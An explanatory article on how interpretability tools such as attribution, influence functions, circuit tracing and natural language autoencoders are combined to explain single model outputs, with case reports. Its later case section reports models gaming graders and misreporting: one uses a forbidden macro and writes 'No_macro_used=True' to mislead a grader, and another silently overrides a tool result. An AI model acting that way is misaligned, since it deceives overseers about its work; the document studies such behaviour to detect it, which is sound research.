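# Combining Several Interpretability Tools to Explain a Single Model Output

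## The tools that explain a single output

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what models learn and why they behave as they do. Some of this work describes a model in general, and some tries to explain why a model produced a particular output from a given input. A developer may suspect, for instance, that the model copied an answer from a page in its training data. Researchers have built several kinds of tool for explaining single outputs, and they often join two or more in a *pipeline*, which combines their results into one explanation.

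The model being explained is usually a language model, a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. After "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a much higher logit than other tokens.

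The question "Why did the model write Paris?" is vague because much of what raises the logit of "Paris" also raises that of "Lyon", such as the sentence being in English, the grammar calling for a name, and the topic being France. Investigators get a sharper question by asking why the model wrote "Paris" rather than "Lyon". They then explain the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Lyon", so the shared causes cancel out. The word that should count depends on the alternative they choose, and would be "capital" for "Lyon" but "France" for "London".

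The causes of that number can lie in four places. The *prompt* is the text the model receives. The *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes as it turns this prompt into this output. The *training data* shaped the weights, and the weights and the prompt together determine the activations and so the output. Several explanations of "Paris" can therefore be true at once, because each can describe a different part of this process.

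### A common notation

Largely separate research communities developed tools for the prompt, the training data and the model's internal parts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts the three kinds of tools into one framework. A model $f$ turns an input $x$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_d$ into an output $f(x)$. For that output, an attribution method assigns a score $\phi_i(x)$ to the $i$-th part of the input, $\psi_j(x)$ to the $j$-th training example, or $\gamma_k(x)$ to the $k$-th internal component, such as a neuron.

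Zhang and colleagues show that the techniques behind the scores are largely the same. One can perturb something and watch the output, compute a gradient, or fit a simple linear model to the results of many perturbations. The computation required varies greatly depending on what is removed. Rerunning a model without one word or one neuron takes a moment, but removing one training example means retraining the model, so data attribution relies heavily on approximation.

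A gradient measures *sensitivity*, or how fast the output would move under a tiny change. An *intervention* makes the change and runs the model again. Gradients take little compute and often predict the direction of the effect correctly, but they can be misleading when the real change is large. Retrieval measures only similarity, so it doesn't show how a change would affect the output.

| Tool | What it scores | Meaning of the score | Kind of evidence |
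| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Stored texts, training examples or activations | Resemblance to the case at hand | Similarity |
| Input attribution, $\phi_i(x)$ | Parts of the prompt | Contribution to the output | Sensitivity from gradients; intervention from deleting or replacing words |
| Training data attribution, $\psi_j(x)$ | Training examples | Estimated change in the output without the example, or with more weight on it | Sensitivity; intervention only after retraining |
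| Component attribution, $\gamma_k(x)$ | Neurons, attention heads and other internal parts | Contribution to the output | Intervention from ablation; sensitivity from gradient shortcuts |
| Parameter-level analysis | Weights, or units that the weights define | Part of the computation that those weights carry out | Description from reading weights; intervention from removing, swapping or editing them |

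### Retrieval

Retrieval is the easiest tool to run and to understand. One common version is BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes another version, OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest passages that also occur word for word in a model's output. Given a short biography of Celine Dion, it finds strings such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". This works well for memorised facts, but Barez and colleagues point out that for a translation or a poem, the matching passages do not explain how the model put them together.

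A subtler version compares texts by the model's own internal representation of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds such a search into the model and defines it as

$$\text{TopK}_{D \in \mathcal{D}}\; \text{sim}\big(r_\theta(x),\, r_\theta(D)\big),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the part of the model that turns a text into a vector, $D$ is a document in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, sim is a measure of how close two vectors lie, and TopK keeps the closest few. It is tempting to read the results as causes, because the model itself supplied the vectors. The paper rules that reading out under the plain heading "Similarity not causation": a claim of influence would need an estimate of what retraining without the document would do.

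### Input attribution

Input attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the prompt. A natural first attempt is to take the gradient of the output with respect to each part, but this can miss inputs that affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives no credit to the network's only input.

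Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the slopes along the whole way from a neutral starting point to the actual input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $x'$ is the *baseline*, an input that represents the absence of content (a black image, or a zero vector in place of each word's vector), and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the $i$-th parts of the real input and the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real input, and the fraction is the slope of the output at each point on the way. In the one-variable network with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way to $x = 2$ and 0 for the second half. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always sum to $f(x)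 - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Completeness fixes the sum of the inputs' contributions but not how that sum is divided among them. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller input determines the result. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input one half. The paper describes preferring one result over the other as "somewhat subjective". Two methods can therefore disagree about the same output without either being wrong, because they define "contribution" differently.

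Longer answers are harder to explain because the model predicts each token partly from the tokens it has just written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, observe that the usual methods score every token of an answer against the prompt and add up the results, which misses any influence that passes through earlier generated text. For example, if a model works out a subtotal and then uses it in its final answer, that answer depends on the prompt mainly through the subtotal, which direct scores don't capture. Walker and Ewetz build a graph of influences among all tokens and trace credit back along its paths, which improved their measures of faithfulness by up to 40% on average. The graph is still a simplification, because it drops negative influences and treats the rest as shares that sum to one. The method makes no difference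 when the answer is a single token.

### Training data attribution

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines training data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were absent or weighted differently. The direct method is *leave-one-out* retraining, which means removing the example, training the model again and comparing the outputs. This takes many training runs even at a small scale. To check attribution scores on GPT2-small, an early language model, *LoRIF* (2026) tested the removal of just 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences. Because training is partly random, it repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

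Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics into machine learning. Instead of removing an example, they ask what would happen if its weight in training changed by a tiny amount, which calculus can answer without any retraining. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the score of training example $x^{(j)}$ for an input $x$ is

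$$\psi_j(x) = \nabla_\theta L(x, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x^{(j)}, \hat\theta).$$

$L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly, and $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights. Each $\nabla_\theta L$ is a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the loss on that example fastest, and $\top$ marks the dot product of two vectors. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data constrain the weights in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse $H^{-1}$ increases the contribution of weakly constrained directions. With $n$ training examples, removing $x^{(j)}$ should change the loss on $x$ by about $\psi_j(x)/n$. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets a positive score as meaning that removing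 the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. The same derivation works for quantities other than the loss, such as the logit difference between "Paris" and "Lyon".

The shortcut assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its exact minimum. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for simple classifiers of handwritten digits. Large neural networks satisfy neither assumption, and Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly on them. Newer versions replace $H$ with a better-behaved matrix and estimate how the weights would respond to more emphasis on one example while the model stays close to its current weights and predictions. That is a reasonable thing to estimate, but it differs from how the model would have turned out if it had never seen that example.

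### A worked example

A model with a single weight is enough to show how retrieval and influence come apart. Take the model $y = wx$ and three training examples, written as (input, answer): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−4, −12). Least squares picks the $w$ that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible, which is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$:

$$w = \frac{1 + 4 + 48}{1 + 4 + 16} = \frac{53}{21} \approx 2.52 .$$

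At $x = 2$ the model predicts 5.05. Why 5.05, when the training data contain that very input with the answer 2?

Retrieval returns the example (2, 2), which matches the input exactly. Removing each example in turn and refitting shows how each one affected the prediction at $x = 2$. The last column gives the influence-function estimate of this effect.

| Removed example | New $w$ | Prediction at $x = 2$ | Actual change | Influence estimate |
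| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2.52 | 5.05 | | |
| (1, 1) | 2.60 | 5.20 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| (2, 2) | 2.88 | 5.76 | +0.72 | +0.58 |
| (−4, −12) | 1.00 | 2.00 | −3.05 | −0.73 |

The example least like the query, (−4, −12), is responsible for the odd prediction of 5.05. Without it, the model predicts 2. The most similar example, (2, 2), lowers the prediction, which rises to 5.76 when that example is removed. Presenting (2, 2) as the reason for 5.05 would therefore get the direction of its effect wrong.

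Influence functions get the signs and the order of the effects right, but they estimate the largest effect at about a quarter of its true size. The formula holds for tiny changes, and dropping (−4, −12) is a large change because that point supplies 16 of the 21 units in the denominator. A single example seldom has such weight in a training set of billions of texts, though a large group of similar texts might.

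The remaining two tools give correct results, but neither identifies (−4, −12). Integrated gradients with baseline 0 give the input $x$ a score of 5.05, which is the entire prediction. Setting $w$ to zero takes the prediction from 5.05 to 0, which attributes the entire prediction to the weight as well.

Koh and Liang explain the gap between similarity and influence more generally, using a model that classifies handwritten digits as ones or sevens. Influence depends on how badly the model fits a training example and on how much changing the model would worsen its fit to the other examples. A similarity score includes neither. They found training images of sevens that lowered the model's confidence that a test image was a seven. Pixel similarity would count every training seven as helpful, because pixel values are never negative.

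Language models show the same split, though less clearly. In Barez and colleagues' example, a model translates an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text is a celebrity profile that alternates between English and Chinese sentences. It has nothing to do with dogs, but text like it could teach a model to translate.

Whether influence methods or BM25 do better depends on the test. *Under the Influence* (2026) took a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens and checked how many of the ten top-ranked training texts had the property that the query was about. For "there is" sentences, influence methods scored up to 86%. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", they scored only 30%, while BM25 scored 100%, presumably because such sentences can be identified by the words they contain. On facts, influence methods scored at most 35%, and BM25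 scored lower. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also finds BM25 ahead on some earlier benchmarks and behind on others.

The conflict comes partly from what these benchmarks count as a right answer. A test that scores methods on finding the training text that states a fact is close to a search task. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that the goal of attribution is not to find shared wording, and uses retraining without the top-ranked examples as the ground truth. By that standard, a method may correctly identify what influenced the output even if it misses the page that states the fact.

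### Component attribution

The basic move in component attribution is *ablation*: switch a part off and see what happens. The score of component $c_k$ is

$$\gamma_k(x) = f(x) - f(x \mid c_k \leftarrow 0),$$

where $f(x)$ is the normal output, for example the logit difference between "Paris" and "Lyon", and $f(x \mid c_k \leftarrow 0)$ is the output for the same prompt after the investigator has set the component's contribution to zero and left the others alone. If the difference between "Paris" and "Lyon" falls from 6 to 1, the component gets a score of 5.

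Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement, so investigators also use the component's average value or its value on another prompt. Using the value from another prompt is called *activation patching*. For example, they might run "The capital of Italy is", copy in one activation from the France prompt, and see whether the output moves towards "Paris". Testing every component this way takes many runs, but a gradient version needs only three passes through the network. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the slope of the output with respect to the component's activation, which estimates the effect of the patch instead of measuring it directly.

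An ablation gives causal evidence about the prompt and replacement tested, but its result can be hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that altering pixels in an image may lower the score simply because the new image is unlike those the network was trained on. Zeroing a component can likewise put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. A small effect is also ambiguous, since other components can compensate for the missing one.

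Researchers can also ablate components other than neurons or attention heads (the parts that carry information from one token to another). Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers first train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of features, and then ablate the features. They usually label a feature based on the texts on which it is most active, so the label rests only on a correlation until an ablation supports it.

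### Parameter-level analysis

Much of the work called parameter-level analysis actually studies activations. A researcher who labels a neuron by the texts that activate it, or who traces an answer through the features of a sparse autoencoder, describes what the network computes on certain inputs but does not examine the weights that do the computing. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), activations hold information, while weights read, transform and write it. Finding a feature in the activations does not show which weights created it or which ones use it.

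Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, strings all the weights of a network into one long vector and splits that vector into components of the same length. Training pushes the components towards three properties:

- They add up to the original weights. A penalty on the squared difference enforces this.
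- Few of them suffice for any one input. The method scores every component by gradients, keeps the top few, and trains those to reproduce the full network's output.
- Each is simple, in that it involves few layers and few directions within a layer.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single vector of weights to represent that fact. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on prompts that use the fact, and deleting the vector should not affect the output on other prompts. They tested their method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

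Real models have proved harder to decompose. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model, though a very small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. The pieces that a given input doesn't need should be removable in any combination, so the training procedure searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage and penalises that damage. As a proof of concept, they then rewrote by hand the weights behind the model's predictions about emotions.

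Cao and colleagues worked with models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, but for their main comparison they decomposed only one weight matrix in each of three models. To test whether the pieces made sense, they gave a language model five texts, four of which activate the same piece, and asked it to find the fifth. On the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 0.62, while the method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 0.20, the same as guessing. However, Cao and colleagues ran the rival method themselves, on a much larger model than Bushnaq and colleagues had used. The method of Cao and colleagues does better partly because it also uses the activations. A weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone don't determine which decomposition the model uses. We can't yet fully explain a large model's output in terms of its weights, and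 the "parameter" step in a pipeline is usually something more modest.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model does and *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader. It can easily be one without the other, because readers judge plausibility by how a sensible person would solve the task, and the model may have solved it some other way.

One early test of image attribution measured how much of the credit fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to this test, using the example of a cabbage butterfly photograph in which their method also highlighted the leaf under the insect. The leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly, in which case a correct attribution would score lower for including it. When an attribution looks strange, the fault may lie with the model or with the attribution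 method, and they could not think of an experiment that would show which.

The opposite error is more dangerous because nobody investigates an explanation that seems fine. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Their heat maps can look convincing, but they cannot explain what the network learned. In the same survey, Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing".

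Explanations can also be faithful to different degrees. Braun and colleagues point out that different weights can produce the same behaviour, so an explanation can predict every output correctly and still describe a mechanism that the network does not have. Someone who wants to predict an output can use a less faithful explanation than someone who wants to edit the weights.

Explaining an output doesn't show that it is correct. The worked example has a complete and faithful explanation for the prediction of 5.05, but if (−4, −12) was a typing error, 5.05 is still a bad answer. Conversely, a retrieved encyclopedia page that names Paris as the capital of France is good evidence that the model's answer is true, but it is not by itself evidence of why the model gave that answer.

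## Case reports: one output explained with several tools

Researchers who build a pipeline usually present it through a *case report*, in which they run the tools on one output and write up the resulting explanation. The tools can work *side by side*, each analysing the same output independently, leaving the reader to combine the results. They can work *in sequence*, with one tool's result determining the next tool's input, as when component attribution picks out ten neurons and a second tool finds the texts that activate them. Or an investigator, human or AI, can choose the tools *step by step*, looking at each result before deciding what to run next.

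The arrangement of the tools affects what can go wrong. Running them in sequence saves work because later tools have less to examine, but they can't examine anything an earlier tool discarded. If the neuron that mattered ranked eleventh, labelling the top ten won't find it. An investigator can notice the gap and go back, but makes many small choices (which token to inspect, which lead to drop, when to stop), and the published account includes few of them. Running tools side by side avoids both problems, but the results may answer different questions, and a reader can still combine the answers into one explanation.

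### Early combinations

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, complained that researchers normally studied interpretability techniques in isolation, and set out to combine them. They worked with GoogLeNet, a network that classifies images, and asked why it favoured one label for a picture over another. Their main example runs in sequence:

1. Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a given channel, meaning a detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. A user can then recognise the channel as, say, a floppy-ear detector.
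2. Component attribution keeps the channels that contributed most to the labels in question. It estimates each contribution as the activation multiplied by the gradient.
3. When the user points at a channel, a heat map shows where in the picture it was active.

Each step supplies information the others lack. A heat map over the pixels may show that the dog's head mattered, but not what the network detected there. A list of channels may include "floppy ear" without showing where the ear was.

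Olah and colleagues also imagined, but did not build, a version that used Koh and Liang's influence functions to show which training images had most caused the floppy-ear detectors to fire and which had most affected the final label. They questioned whether a neuron keeps the same meaning from one image to the next and whether attribution methods can be trusted. The first problem was less likely to show up in their demonstration, because they had picked GoogLeNet for its unusually meaningful neurons.

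The general argument for combining tools is an analogy with engineering, where progress often comes from applying many techniques together. Image classifiers improved quickly this way, and in reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), the 2017 system Rainbow set a new record by combining existing improvements to one algorithm. Some interpretability tools are also easy to combine, because those that shape a model during training rarely interfere with those that analyse it afterwards. However, an explanation of a single output usually has no score to show whether a combination helped, as image classifiers and game-playing programs do.

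### ELIA and the capital of France

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) apply several interpretability tools side by side to the prompt "The capital of France is". ELIA is a web application for people without specialist training, and they tried it out on 18 students. It analyses OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes an explanation from each tool's charts and data.

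Input attribution comes first, and as expected, it gave "France" the highest score of any token in the prompt. Another ELIA explanation in the same paper, also of text about the French capital, lists a full stop, "The" and "of" as the most important tokens. The written explanation says that "of" helped connect "capital" to "France" and so led to the right answer. If two such different rankings can both support the same account of how the model reached its answer, the ranking isn't a test of that account.

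The next tool compares the prompt with *function vectors*. In ELIA, a function vector is the average activation over five example prompts for one kind of task, such as naming capitals or translating into German. ELIA takes the new prompt's activation at the last token and last layer, and ranks 120 of these averages by how closely their directions match it. This is a form of retrieval, so it shows similarity, not cause. The prompt scored highly on "country capitals" and on "next item", a category with prompts such as "After 'Monday' comes".

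The first of those matches is partly circular. The example prompts that Eidt and Feldhus list for "country capitals" include "The capital of France is" itself, so the prompt helped define the category that it then matched. Suppose the five example activations $v_1, \dots, v_5$ had equal length and nothing in common, so that they lay at right angles to one another. The similarity between $v_1$ and their average would still be

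$$\cos\Big(v_1, \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} v_i\Big) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45,$$

compared with 0 for an average that left $v_1$ out. Real activations overlap, so the boost will have a different size, but including a prompt in the average can never lower its score. The match with "next item" may have a dull explanation too, since both categories contain unfinished statements.

The last tool, circuit tracing, is meant to show how the model produces its output. It trains a sparse network to imitate the model's internal computation with features like those of a sparse autoencoder, then graphs how the features influence one another from prompt to output. On the France prompt, ELIA's graph had features labelled "article usage" and "country-related information" in the early layers, "country-related terms" in the middle layers, and "Geographical knowledge" and "country-related phrases" in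 the late layers. Eidt and Feldhus describe this as a systematic build-up from basic grammar to sophisticated geographical knowledge.

I find it hard to see which graph would have ruled that description out.

ELIA's more detailed account of a France prompt places a "country capitals" feature as early as layer 4 and features for "article structures" as late as layer 21, the reverse of the supposed order. The written explanation attributes the late features to the model building "more complex grammatical frameworks". None of the labels mentions Paris. A feature for country-related phrases may well be active on any text about France, so it does little to explain why the model wrote "Paris" rather than "Lyon". The labels may be coarse partly because ELIA's sparse network has only 512 features per layer.

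ELIA also has a document search, called "influence tracing", but the France case doesn't use it. The search turns the user's prompt into a vector and finds the nearest documents in Dolma, a large collection of training text. Because the search uses only the prompt, it would return the same documents if the model had written "Lyon".

An automatic fact-check accompanies the explanations. Qwen2.5-VL-72B splits its own text into separate claims, and a program compares the numerical ones with the tools' data. For vaguer claims, the same model acts as judge under a set of fixed rules. For integrated gradients, 56 of 61 claims passed, and over all ten kinds of explanation, 628 of 667 (94%) did. Eidt and Feldhus call the pass rate "faithfulness", but it measures whether the text matches the tools' results, so an accurate description of a misleading result passes. Some claims that passed have little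 to do with the data. For example, the judge accepted that high activation in the late layers suggests a confident answer, on the general principle that late layers bring information together.

Ablation is the only check on the model itself. Across example prompts about facts, code and literature, removing the features and paths selected by circuit tracing changed the output's probability much more than removing random ones. This is causal evidence that the selected parts matter. Random features are a weak baseline, though, because most features in a sparse network are inactive on any one prompt, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Ablation also doesn't test the labels, since a feature can affect the probability of "Paris" without having anything to do with geography.

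A stricter test would predict which answer the model gives after a change. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Their graph contained two routes to this answer, one from Dallas through Texas to Austin and one directly from Dallas to Austin, which the model might have memorised.

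To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groupings of features before measuring any effects, and many other outcomes were possible, including no change. The equivalent test for ELIA would be to insert features from a prompt about Italy and see whether "Paris" becomes "Rome".

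### Three views of one passage

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents *Steerling-8B*, a model with a built-in side-by-side pipeline. For one passage of output, the paper shows a heat map of the prompt, a ranking of concepts and a list of similar training texts.

The heat map uses integrated gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. This baseline suits Steerling because the model was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so the mask token appeared throughout training and stands for missing information. Most language models have no such token, and a baseline of zeros puts them in a state that never occurred in training.

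The concept ranking relies on a special layer just before the output. This layer splits the model's final activation into known concepts $\hat{k}$, which have labels in words, unknown concepts $\hat{u}$, which the model found for itself, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. If $W_y$ is the vector of output weights for token $y$, then the token's logit is

$$\text{logit}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon .$$

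The three terms add up exactly, and the first two split further into one contribution per concept. Few attribution methods provide such an exact breakdown. But the equation covers only the last step of the computation, from concepts to logits, so it doesn't show why the earlier layers activated those concepts or whether a concept's label describes it well.

The ranking also scores each concept by its contribution to the tokens the model wrote, without comparing that to its contribution to alternative tokens. Suppose a "France" concept adds 5 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Lyon", while a "capital cities" concept adds 2 to "Paris" and nothing to "Lyon". "France" ranks first, even though only "capital cities" favours "Paris" over "Lyon". Scoring each concept by the difference between its contributions to the two tokens would fix this, and the difference is easy to compute because the output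 layer is linear.

The training texts come from the model's built-in similarity search, which has an extra step that could introduce errors. A different model produced the vectors in the index, so a small network first translates Steerling's vector for the passage into the other model's space.

The three views therefore rest on sensitivity, exact arithmetic and similarity respectively, although a single figure shows them side by side to illustrate what the system can display. Steerling also lets a user strengthen or weaken a concept during generation, which would be a natural way to test the concept ranking on the same passage.

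### Matches to the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of retrieval in sequence. It first searches the model's training data for word-for-word matches with the output. For the largest model it supports, that data contains 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace keeps the matching passages with the lowest *unigram probability*, the product of the frequencies of a passage's tokens, which favours long and unusual wording. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks the documents with BM25 by their similarity to the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

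Liu and colleagues give three examples. A statement that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair" appears verbatim in web pages, which a user can open to judge the source. A story in the style of Tolkien contains "I'm going on an adventure", which also occurs in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. In a solution to a competition mathematics problem, the step calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 matches a text from the last stage of training.

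The Space Needle example works well because checking a fact requires only a source. In the mathematics example, the match can't show that the model learned the calculation from that text, because a model that had learned to do such sums in general would write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes.

The filter adds to the temptation because it keeps a number of stretches equal to 5% of the answer's length, about 23 for an average answer, even when the best matches are ordinary. Nearly every answer will therefore have highlighted passages, whether or not the model copied anything.

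They did test the ranking more widely, on 98 conversations from internal use. A human expert rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top-ranked document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. These scores, from an early version of the system, show that it tends to find documents on the right topic, but they don't measure how often a retrieved document affected the answer.

### Debugging with natural language autoencoders

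*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports several step-by-step investigations, most of them on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The main tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, consists of two language models. One receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this tool uses ordinary English in place of a sparse autoencoder's features, which someone has to label after training.

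Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can grade a description directly. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, a description counts as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the true activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

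A description can produce a good reconstruction even if some of its statements are false, and many are. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were more reliable than statements about details, and that statements recurring across several tokens were more often true.

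The descriptions also sound like thoughts partly by design. The researchers asked another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about", then trained the system on the resulting summaries before the main training. They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

#### The Russian reply

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another foreign language. In one such transcript, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The word "vodka" in the prompt was an obvious possible cause, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which rules out "vodka" as the explanation.

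They then looked at five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

These references kept appearing, often before any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. Somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples that fit this description.

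This is a much better case than the one about the capital of France, because the researchers stated a specific suspicion before they looked, and the training data could easily have contained nothing to support it. The cause also explains the oddest part of the behaviour, the fixation on faint cues.

Other evidence suggests that natural language autoencoders can pick up this sort of information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on facts that a text only hints at, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The open model Qwen3-8B usually identified such facts more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself.

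The faulty training examples could have caused the Russian reply, but to show that they did, the researchers would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the switching stopped. They report no such experiment. All five transcripts also came from conversations where the model switched languages. If the descriptions mention Russian just as often before the model answers in English, those mentions don't explain the switch well. Someone might also have guessed that the data was faulty from the behaviour alone.

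#### The ignored calculator

In another test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result.

An *attribution graph*, the output of circuit tracing, supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The graph is built from sparse features and gradients, so it doesn't just repeat the first interpretability method.

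The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They may be right, but the graph doesn't settle it, because it shows which number prevailed and not why the model didn't mention the other. On the more alarming question of whether the model planned to deceive, the evidence therefore comes from one tool and the investigators' interpretation of it.

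#### Reasoning about rewards

The third case involved Claude Mythos Preview, a different Anthropic model. During training, it was told not to use a macro (a stored set of commands) but used one anyway, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions contained reasoning about misleading a grader, none of which appeared in the model's written output.

The researchers studied this kind of behaviour in a toy problem with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asks for a random odd number, but the instructions contain a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's descriptions of the model's activations, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation at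 one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit did not add a request for odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward.

This is good causal evidence about the toy problem, but the model and task differ from those that produced the macro that prompted the work. The toy behaviour is also fragile. It depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

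#### The wrong answer that kept coming back

Anthropic describes the remaining case in the system card it released with Claude Opus 4.6. On a geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24, and then wrote 48, with growing signs of frustration. It did this because training had rewarded 48. The training records showed that the answer key for that problem was wrong.

An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. An activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, produced text that gave 48 as the standard answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected memorised wrong answers when they later applied their own tool to the same behaviour.

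In the Russian case, investigators used the tools before examining the training data. Here, the investigators already had an explanation, and the tools' results fitted it. The known training error makes the explanation credible, but the case provides little evidence about whether the tools would have led anyone to it.

### From one case to a general claim

A well-tested case can show that a mechanism exists, which can be enough to refute a general claim. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". This contradicts the natural assumption, which the researchers shared, that a language model writes verse one word at a time and finds a rhyme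 only when it reaches the end of the line.

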